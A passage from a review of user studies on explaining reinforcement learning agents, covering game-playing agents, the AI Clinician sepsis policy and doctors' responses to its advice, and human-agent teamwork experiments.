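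Participants then decided which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. Neither kind of altered frame improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that to judge whether an agent's strategy was good, people needed to know the game well in addition to understanding what the agent was trying to do. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can do better by eating blue ghosts.

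### The earlier result for saliency maps

Huber and colleagues compare their findings with a 2021 study of saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man agents. Its 133 participants watched videos of selected moments, with highlights added for about half of them. The highlights did not help participants understand the agents. Participants reached 37% of the maximum score, while the GANterfactual-RL group reached 55%.

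Those percentages come from different tests, since the saliency study used different agents and let people choose three objects instead of two. It is fairer to compare how much each explanation improved scores within its own study. Altered frames raised scores by 28 percentage points over the original frames, while saliency maps produced no detectable improvement.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why the maps failed. A map shows what the agent attends to, but lay people find it hard to infer how that affects its decisions. Highlights are also difficult to follow in a moving video. If the video was the main problem, still images with highlights might have worked better.

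### Identifying a goal from one situation

Towers and colleagues used still images for their saliency maps, but the maps didn't help. Their 100 participants had to identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man from one situation and one explanation. The four possible goals were eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The researchers included the last goal to test whether people would recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player. Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanations, giving 400 answers per explanation.

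| Explanation | What participants saw | Right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

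Guessing would get 25% of answers right on average, and 400 guesses would usually score between 21% and 29%. So SARFA was not reliably worse than guessing, and the description of the next action was not reliably better. The best of the 100 participants got nine of their 16 answers right.

The result for predicted rewards depends mostly on one goal. Only the agent that wanted to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified this goal 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The next-action sentences seemed to work for the survival goal, which participants identified 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers, when it was correct in only 100, so the high score may partly reflect how often they guessed it.

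With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues think the features people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network relied on. A map also doesn't show why an object matters to the agent, so a highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is hunting it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught.

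Puri and colleagues had concluded from studies of people and chess positions that SARFA's maps were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. This doesn't conflict with the Ms. Pac-Man result, because a map can clearly show which pieces matter to a move without helping people work out the agent's long-term goal.

The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour. It worked best for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the first. The study didn't show participants an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the current situation, so it can't establish whether finding a similar moment in the training data added anything. Towers had also helped develop the two methods that did best. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions confused some participants and that they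 asked only four questions per explanation.

### Explanations that display the answer

Some studies report much larger gains, but their participants could read the answer, or most of it, directly from the explanation. Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition on a driving game (127 people) and Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Participants judged which of two rewards an agent cared about more, such as driving fast or keeping to the right. Some saw bars showing how much of each reward the agent expected.

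The bars significantly improved participants' answers in both games. Choosing decisive moments instead of typical ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man without the bars. Septon and colleagues say that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Participants had to identify which reward the agent preferred, and the longest bar usually showed it. The bars also came with still images, while the other participants watched videos, so the groups differed in more than the bars. The COViz study used the same kind of question, which may partly explain why its bars did well too.

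The task was harder when the rewards were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with bars and decisive moments, and 44% with bars and typical moments. Without bars, the figures were 26% and 18%.

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) tested CAPS, a method that draws a policy as a diagram. Each box describes a group of similar states in words, and arrows show which action the agent takes there and where it leads. The researchers used Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They showed 163 online workers one frame from the task and asked which box it belonged to. They then revealed the right box and asked what the agent would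 do next.

| Diagram | People | Right box | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Older diagram without text (Topin and Veloso) | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Older diagram without text (Zahavy and others) | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best diagram, neither of which matches the table's 70% and 16%.

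The car has three possible actions, so guessing would be right a third of the time. People without a diagram scored 3%, which means they shared a wrong theory rather than guessing, probably that the car should accelerate towards the flag. The researchers chose the three frames by hand. If intuition had been right in more of them, the benefit of any diagram would have looked smaller.

CAPS gives the agent's usual action for every box, so people mainly need to find the right box. Of those who found it, 89% also got the action right. This is good evidence that people can use the diagram, and that plain-language labels make it much easier to read. It doesn't show what they would remember about the policy without the diagram.

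In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) applied similar ideas to teams of agents that each act on their own limited view. They summarized all the agents' tasks in one plan that shows which tasks must come before others. Twenty people used both this summary and an adapted older method that drew a separate diagram for each agent. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with the older method.

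In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. They then predicted what would happen in a search-and-rescue scenario. They did much better with the new explanations on all three types of question. But the new explanations listed both possible and certain conditions and tasks, while the old ones listed only the certain ones. Part of the improvement may come from this extra information. Neither study included a group without explanations, so they show which explanation is better but not how much either one helps.

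### Why feeling informed is a poor guide

Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer and, at the end, how well they had understood each explanation.

| Explanation | Answers given confidently | Right when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
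| SARFA | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but they were right only about half as often with the sentences. They rated their understanding of predicted rewards lowest, although predicted rewards led to the second-highest accuracy. With the next-action sentences, people got 21% of the answers they were very confident about right, compared with 29% of those they were unconfident about. Some of these categories contained very few answers, so that difference is uncertain, but high confidence clearly didn't mean high accuracy. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken that ease for an understanding of the agent.

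In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said the explanation was useful, but the 30 who were shown retrieved frames got no better at finding the faulty agent.

Satisfaction ratings can also be too low, so a team that relies on them might reject an explanation that improves understanding. In Huber and colleagues' study, people who saw only the original frames rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those who also saw Olson's altered frames. People with GANterfactual-RL's frames scored highest on understanding but were no more satisfied than those with only the original frames. Some complained about visual flaws in the altered frames.

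Two studies found some agreement between people's ratings and their performance. Liu and colleagues asked about 50 students to explore CAPS diagrams by posing "what if" questions. Confidence rose for 29% of the students in a simple grid world and 48% in Mountain Car, and fell for nearly a fifth in each. The abstract gives "at least 68.2%", but no table matches that figure. In Mountain Car, 95% of those who became more confident correctly said how many steps the agent would need, compared with 75% of those who became less confident. But only eight people became less confident, and the study had no comparison group, so the students might have become more confident just by spending time with the task.

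Boggess and colleagues found that people rated the better written explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. The summaries also improved performance but raised only one of the seven ratings. Since ratings don't reliably rise with performance, a builder has to measure performance too.

### How the tasks differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if one looks at what participants still had to work out after reading the explanation.

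| Task | What the explanation displayed | What participants had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ignored object (Olson and colleagues) | Ten altered frames per agent | Which object never changes | Large gain |
| Predict the next action (Liu and colleagues) | The usual action for each group of states | Which group the frame belongs to | Large gain |
| Compare two rewards (Septon and colleagues) | A bar for each reward | Which bar is longer | Gain |
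| Name the most important object (Huber and colleagues) | Five altered frames per agent | Which changes reflect the agent's strategy | Gain |
| Identify the goal (Towers and colleagues, SARFA) | Highlights on one frame | What the agent wants with the highlighted objects | No better than guessing |
| Choose an agent for a purpose (Huber and colleagues) | Five altered frames per agent | Which strategy works better in the game | No gain |

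The number of examples probably matters as well. An object staying still is a strong clue when it happens in ten altered frames but means little in just one. Towers and colleagues showed a single situation per question, so participants could not notice such a pattern. SARFA might have done better if participants had seen ten maps from the same agent, although the 2021 study found no benefit from showing people many highlighted frames.

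These possible reasons for the pattern were proposed after the results were known, and the studies also differed in their games, participants and comparison groups. An experiment could separate the causes by testing several kinds of agent explanation on several of these tasks with comparable groups. Participants so far were mostly students, local residents and online workers, and the agents played games or moved around simple simulated worlds.

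Testing what doctors had learned about a treatment policy would take more than one task. Suppose a display for the invented policy shows doctors ten altered patients, whose records also include heart rate, which the formula does not use. Pressure, lactate and fluid change from patient to patient but heart rate does not, so doctors could correctly conclude that the policy does not use it. Suppose the display also wrongly gives 70 instead of 75 as the pressure at which the first patient's recommendation switches to fluid. The same doctors would then predict fluid for a patient with a pressure of 72, a lactate of 3 and 2.5 litres given. But D for that patient is −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the policy would recommend the drug.

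## Testing whether doctors make better treatment decisions

Researchers have tested whether advice and explanations improve medical decisions by giving intensive-care doctors sepsis cases and asking them to choose doses of fluid and vasopressors. Much of this work builds on one policy, the AI Clinician. Doctors often changed their doses after seeing advice, but in the two experiments that compared advice with and without feature importance, the explanation made almost no difference to the treatments they chose. Only one experiment scored those choices.

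### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They split each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, which serve as the policy's states. In each state, the policy chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

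The AI Clinician has so few states that its policy is a table of Q-values rather than a deep network. Each state is a cluster of patients with similar values on more than 40 measurements. A doctor can't easily tell why a patient belongs to one cluster rather than another, so most explanations of the AI Clinician have tried to explain this.

### The dispute over judging it from past data

Komorowski and colleagues could not try the policy on patients, so they estimated its performance from the records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice:

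weight = (product of the policy's probabilities for the treatments given) / (product of the doctors' probabilities for them)

estimated value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

The scale runs from −100 if every patient dies to +100 if every patient survives. In a second set of records, from 128 other hospitals, doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the policy 84.5. Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to survival rates of about 78% and 92%, so the policy would have prevented almost two thirds of the deaths. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

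This kind of estimate can depend on very few patients. If doctors choose between two treatments equally often and make ten decisions for each patient, a patient whose treatment matches the policy all ten times gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets 0. Only about one patient in 1,024 will match, so 17,000 records would yield an estimate based on about 17 people. Researchers reduce this problem by assuming that the policy sometimes picks other actions, which means evaluating a slightly different policy, or by capping the largest weights, which can bias the result.

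*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) also summarises a 2019 argument that such a policy may learn to recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients, because the usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while rarely used ones can have high but unreliable estimates. Suppose 40% of the patients in one group survive whatever they are given, and doctors have tried each of 24 unusual treatments on six of them. The chance that at least five of the six survive on a particular treatment is about 4%, but the chance that this happens with at least one of the 24 is about 63%, in which case the policy would recommend that treatment.

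The low mortality among patients who got the recommended doses is also weak evidence because of confounding. Doctors tend to give unusually large doses to patients who are deteriorating and already more likely to die.

In February 2019, Jeter questioned the original result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The next month, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published more details of the method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They still described the system as a demonstration of how to make "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions". In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the policy from newer records and obtained a similar score, 83.8. But they used the same evaluation method, so their result doesn't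 answer the objections to that method. They also estimated values for any treatment that doctors had used more than five times in a state, so the six-patient treatments in the example would have qualified.

Some of the AI Clinician's developers then tested its safety without relying on estimated survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors made 21,489 such decisions across the 984,269 data points in the records, and the policy would have made 20,079. The policy did significantly better than doctors on three of the four hazards. Retraining it with a penalty for hazardous decisions reduced its total to 18,929.

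So even the safer version would have made almost 19,000 decisions that its own developers classed as hazardous. Some of these may have been reasonable, and so may some of the doctors' decisions that were classed the same way. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have had reasons that the records don't show.

### Feature importance and prescribed doses

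None of these analyses shows what doctors would do with the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors set the next hour's doses for patients taken from real records. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no extra information, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, and the AI Clinician's doses with feature importance. Other doctors saw the same patients under different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for the same patient across conditions.

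| Information shown | Average difference from unaided fluid dose (ml/h) | Average difference from unaided vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. All the figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers counted a difference of 50 ml in either direction as +50. Two groups of doctors rarely choose the same average dose, so the table would show some difference even if the information had no effect. This problem applies to both AI conditions, however, and there is no sign that the explanation added to the effect of the advice. Doctors also spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

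One possible reason is that the display explained each recommendation by listing the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their group. Suppose the group's average temperature is 37 °C and its average lactate is 3, and a patient has a temperature of 37 °C and a lactate of 6. Temperature would rank near the top and lactate near the bottom. But if the average temperature is about 37 °C in every group, temperature has almost no effect on the patient's group or the recommended dose. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how doctors would respond to a ranking that had passed tests of faithfulness.

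On a scale from 1 to 5, junior and mid-level doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 on average, and senior doctors at 1.97. Neither these ratings nor doctors' general attitudes to AI predicted how closely they followed advice that came with an explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues measured influence, not whether the new doses were better, because they had no agreed right answer to compare them with.

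### Accepting part of the advice

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues used a ranking more closely tied to how the policy sorts patients. For each of the 750 states, they trained a second model to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and used SHAP to score how much each measurement contributed to that prediction. They then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients, chosen because the policy's advice for them differed from what doctors usually did.

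Every clinician treated one patient without advice, one with a text recommendation, one with the recommendation and feature importance, and one with a chart of alternative treatments, in that order. On a 7-point scale, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with feature importance than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the recommendation, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition. The fixed order is a weakness because clinicians had more practice with the system by the time they saw the explanations.

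The think-aloud recordings suggest why a better opinion of the AI didn't lead to more agreement. One clinician rejected the advice after asking why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would lead the policy to recommend fluids and not vasopressors. The chart showed why the patient belonged to a group, but not why the policy recommended one treatment over another for that group. Another clinician had assumed the advice was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart and was puzzled that the chart didn't include it.

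The advice itself was sometimes the obstacle. The policy's dose levels come from dividing the recorded doses into groups of similar size, and one level is just 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven of the 24 clinicians also wanted to examine the patient or use ultrasound before deciding, which would have given them information the policy didn't have.

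Half of the participants accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the dose, or delayed part of the treatment to see how the patient responded. The researchers call this negotiation, and a simple count of agreement would miss it. Seven clinicians were never visibly influenced by the advice. Three either followed each recommendation completely or dismissed it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

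### Rejecting unsafe advice

Researchers often propose explanations as a protection against dangerous advice. To see how doctors handle such advice, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, built a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors went through these steps for six patients:

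1. They examined the patient and the chart, and chose doses for the next hour.
2. They saw the AI's recommended doses together with four explanations.
3. They confirmed or changed their own doses.
4. They said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had invented the advice, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, with doses far too high or far too low. In one case, the advice was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The explanations were a sentence on how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives', the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training.

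Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones, so they let about 13 unsafe recommendations through and stopped about 44 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. It isn't comparable with the 29% for safe advice, which doesn't include such requests. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, in 36% after safe advice and in 57% after unsafe advice.

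The doctors could tell many of the unsafe recommendations from the safe ones, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanations helped them. Every doctor saw explanations in every case, so there was no comparison group without them. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and doctors would probably miss subtler errors more often.

A doctor who would stop the AI from giving an unsafe dose might still move their own prescription toward it. Doctors' shift toward the AI's dose, measured as a proportion of the distance between their first dose and the AI's, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

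### What doctors looked at

The doctors in the mock intensive-care room wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed how often these doctors looked at each part of the room. The results come from the same experiment, so they aren't independent evidence about how often doctors reject unsafe advice.

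| Where doctors looked | Fixations, safe advice | Fixations, unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation, on average | 75 | 94 |

Attention to the whole screen rose by 37%, a statistically significant increase, while attention to each explanation rose by about a quarter, which was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice, but they acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. With only 19 doctors, the data are compatible with both no change in that attention and a fairly large one.

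A bigger limitation is that each patient came with the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely could not have found a flaw that appeared only with the unsafe advice. A faithful explanation would normally change with the recommendation, and might show, for example, that the AI had misread a measurement. This study couldn't test whether such an explanation would help doctors catch the error.

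Doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it. They rated the three past cases lowest, at 1.4.

### Scoring the treatments doctors chose

In October 2026, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues reported an experiment that scored doctors' decisions, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They wrote six difficult cases based on real patients, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five specialists who hadn't seen the AI's advice rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that case.

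The 228 US critical-care physicians each treated four to six of the patients. Each physician received no advice on one case, chosen at random. For the others, each saw advice in one of three formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

The AI ranked treatments by estimated mortality and recommended the one with the lowest, rather than using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It estimated mortality by finding the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and calculating what share of those given each treatment had died in hospital. The ranking can be confounded in the same way as the AI Clinician's values. Doctors withdraw fluids and vasopressors from patients who are recovering, so withdrawing treatment can look like the safest choice. One example display recommended stopping fluids and weaning the patient off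 all vasopressors.

Before the experiment, the researchers evaluated the AI on 6,928 past patients, using weighted importance sampling. Its advice scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual treatment overall. But it scored lower for two groups with whom doctors most want help: 2.98 points lower for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but in both groups the advice did significantly worse, relative to doctors, than for other patients.

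| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column comes from a simulation. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from unaided work, though the single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

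The preregistered analysis, which used the full ratings from 1 to 7, provides weaker evidence of a benefit. Physicians given one recommendation had 1.22 times the odds of a higher-rated decision compared with unaided physicians (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67). The single recommendation may have improved decisions, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

The experiment varied the format of the advice but not its explanation. The single recommendation came with a short note that it was based on deaths among 100 similar patients. No group saw feature importance, and none saw the single recommendation without the note, so the results can't show whether explaining advice leads to better treatment.

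### How doctors improved weak advice

Physicians who saw one recommendation chose the optimal treatment far more often than the recommendation was optimal. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid decisions on one axis and vasopressor decisions on the other. They then compared how often physicians chose the recommended treatment, a treatment one step away, or one further away.

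Physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation, up from 8.0% without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good (21.3% instead of 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% instead of 25.5%), although the increase with poor advice was not statistically significant on its own. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

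The researchers call this adaptation and conclude that physicians adjusted weak advice selectively. For example, with a patient called Margaret, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The AI could not have recommended that plan, because its list of treatments didn't include conditional ones.

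A simpler explanation, which doesn't require physicians to recognise poor advice, is that the recommendation may have pulled everyone one step closer to it. Unaided physicians were already one step away from good advice about half the time, but they were usually further away from poor advice. A one-step pull would therefore move many physicians onto the good recommendations and next to the poor ones, producing the same pattern.

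Moving partway toward the advice helps only if the best treatment lies between the doctor's first choice and the advice. Suppose a doctor plans to give 2 litres of fluid, the AI recommends none, and 1 litre would be best. Moving halfway gives the right dose, even though the advice was wrong. If 3 litres would be best, the same move makes the decision worse. The experiment had only six cases, so the benefit of adaptation may depend on where the best treatments were in those cases.

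The other two formats helped physicians less. Those who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and the increase was about the same for good and poor options. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In written comments, 23 physicians said they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

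### Which information changed doctors' reasoning

In an interview study published earlier in 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues looked more closely at individual pieces of information. They followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about four difficult patients. The displays showed different combinations of predicted risks, other doctors' choices, suggested treatments and notable features of the patient.

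Two of the items resembled feature importance. One listed the patient's measurements that were most typical of similar patients, much like the explanation in the 86-doctor experiment. The researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone. The other listed the patient's most unusual features and changed how physicians reasoned.

For one patient, Deborah, this second list included a history of heart-valve disease, but her notes said that a recent scan showed no current valve disease. The list prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for more evidence about her heart, and they eventually decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the five accepted the AI's assessment that she needed less treatment. Of the six physicians who had no AI display for her, none gave more than a litre. The study can't show whether more fluid was the better decision, because the researchers didn't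 score the treatments.

Just naming a treatment could also make physicians consider it. For another patient, Richard, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered them. Four physicians also reconsidered their plan after learning that few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients.

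The physicians wanted different information at different points. Several said they would look at unusual features only after forming their own impression, or when a patient wasn't improving. One wanted the system to leave out options that no reasonable doctor would choose. Others were frustrated when the system had too little data on the treatment they were considering. Because only five or six physicians saw each combination of patient and display, these observations are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating the size of effects.

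### Counterfactual states

None of these sepsis studies showed doctors a counterfactual state. The closest displays gave predicted mortality under different treatments, which is a counterfactual outcome. For a patient named Heather, the AI predicted the best outcome from giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. One physician disagreed, arguing that she might have a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease and need a higher blood pressure. A counterfactual state would have shown how Heather's condition would have to differ for the AI to recommend vasopressors. If those differences had nothing to do with her kidneys or blood pressure, the physician would have had another reason to doubt the advice.

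The AI Clinician would be a convenient policy for a first trial. Its recommendation changes only when a patient moves into a group with a different recommended treatment, so a program could search for the smallest change in measurements that causes such a move, then look up the new group in the table to confirm that the recommendation changes. The clinician who asked why low urea nitrogen led to fluids and not vasopressors could then see whether any realistic level would have reversed the advice.

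## Testing explanations in teamwork and repeated advice

In the sepsis experiments, doctors could read an explanation before choosing a dose, and each patient was a new case. When someone works beside an agent in real time, reading an explanation takes attention away from the ongoing task. People who work with an agent or receive its advice repeatedly also see the results of earlier decisions, so they can learn how it behaves without any explanation.

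### Understanding a partner while working beside it

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house in Minecraft with a computer-controlled partner. The partner could gather materials and craft items, but only the person could build. It followed two small decision trees, one for guessing what the person was doing and one for choosing its own action. The researchers wrote these trees by hand, so the partner had no learned policy. The study compared showing people no explanation, a status explanation (a short phrase giving the trees' current output), and the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted.

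In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand how the partner made decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do next.

In a second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves and tried to finish the house as fast as possible. Each first built the house alone, and the researchers used their completion times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with status explanations than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and they were slower when shown both trees than when shown only the one for the partner's actions.

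The trees gave people the best understanding when they only watched, but didn't speed up either group when they played. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative partner and lost time reading the trees. The evidence for this is modest, because the researchers divided the players after looking at the data and the experts' slowdown was only just statistically significant. Players still rated the partner as more intelligent when they could see its trees, so ratings didn't match performance, as in the goal-identification tests.

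### Naming the agent's current task

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested status explanations with a learned policy in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent, the manager, chooses a subtask, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and another part carries out the moves. The explanation names the manager's current subtask. It doesn't show what in the kitchen led to the choice, as a feature ranking would, or what would have changed it, as a counterfactual state would.

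The manager chooses again at every step, ten times a second. People in a pilot test found constant messages overwhelming, so the final version sent messages only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks, and at most once every six seconds. Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second sessions.

| Measure | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
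| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per session, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Explanations had no significant effect on performance. The two explanation groups together did worse on average, with 114 points compared to 125 for the group without explanations (p = 0.136). People with explanations improved faster, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087).

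Fernandes and Sardinha think explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But people with explanations may have improved faster only because they started further behind, perhaps because the messages distracted them at first. If the scores are averages over the four sessions, the trend lines rise from about 100 points in the first session to 128 in the last for people with explanations, and from 118 to 132 for the others. The experiment was too small to settle the question because it could reliably detect only large differences.

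Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have worked out how to cooperate with the agent without help. In the text group, several said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions because they were watching the middle of the screen. Their results are therefore weak evidence of the effect of reading the messages. The audio messages were hard to miss, but people rated their workload about the same as with text.

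### When people hear a plan that the agent does not have

Audio explanations weakened people's sense of partnership with the agent. The difference in how bonded they felt to it was significant even after the researchers corrected for testing 13 rating scales. The text group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who got no explanation.

Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to how the manager works. A teammate who announces a task normally intends to finish it, but the manager may pick another subtask a tenth of a second later. One participant in the text group complained that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. Such contradictions would have been harder to overlook with audio. The synthetic voices may also have contributed, since their quality varied between browsers and the researchers didn't control for it.

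If this account is right, an explanation can be faithful and still mislead. The message correctly named the agent's subtask when the agent gave it, but people took it to mean what the agent would do over the next few seconds. A builder could check for this by measuring how often the agent completes the subtasks it announces.

A doctor could misunderstand treatment advice in the same way. The policy recommended fluid for the second invented patient, then switched to the drug after half a litre. If the display had read "fluids first", a doctor might have expected several hours of fluid, although the policy had only compared two options for the current state.

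### Receiving advice at every step

Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, studied an agent that advises a taxi driver where to go next. It has two parts. A neural network predicts how many passengers will request a taxi in each cell of a city grid, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses those predictions to recommend a move. ADESSE explains both parts with three displays:

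- **A list of features** gives the measurements that contributed most to the predicted number of requests at a chosen location, ranked by Shapley values.
- **A coloured map** combines expected requests and available taxis into one number per cell.
- **Arrows** show the move the policy would recommend if the taxi were in each cell. Darker arrows mark cells with a larger gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

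The feature ranking explains the predicted demand but not the policy's recommendation. A driver could learn that the time of day raised the expected demand in a cell without learning why the policy preferred that cell to another. The arrows are closer to counterfactual states because each shows what the policy would choose if only the taxi's location changed. A driver can also act on them by driving to another cell.

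The number behind the map's colours is

index = 0.75 × (expected requests / available taxis) + 0.25 × (expected requests / average requests per cell)

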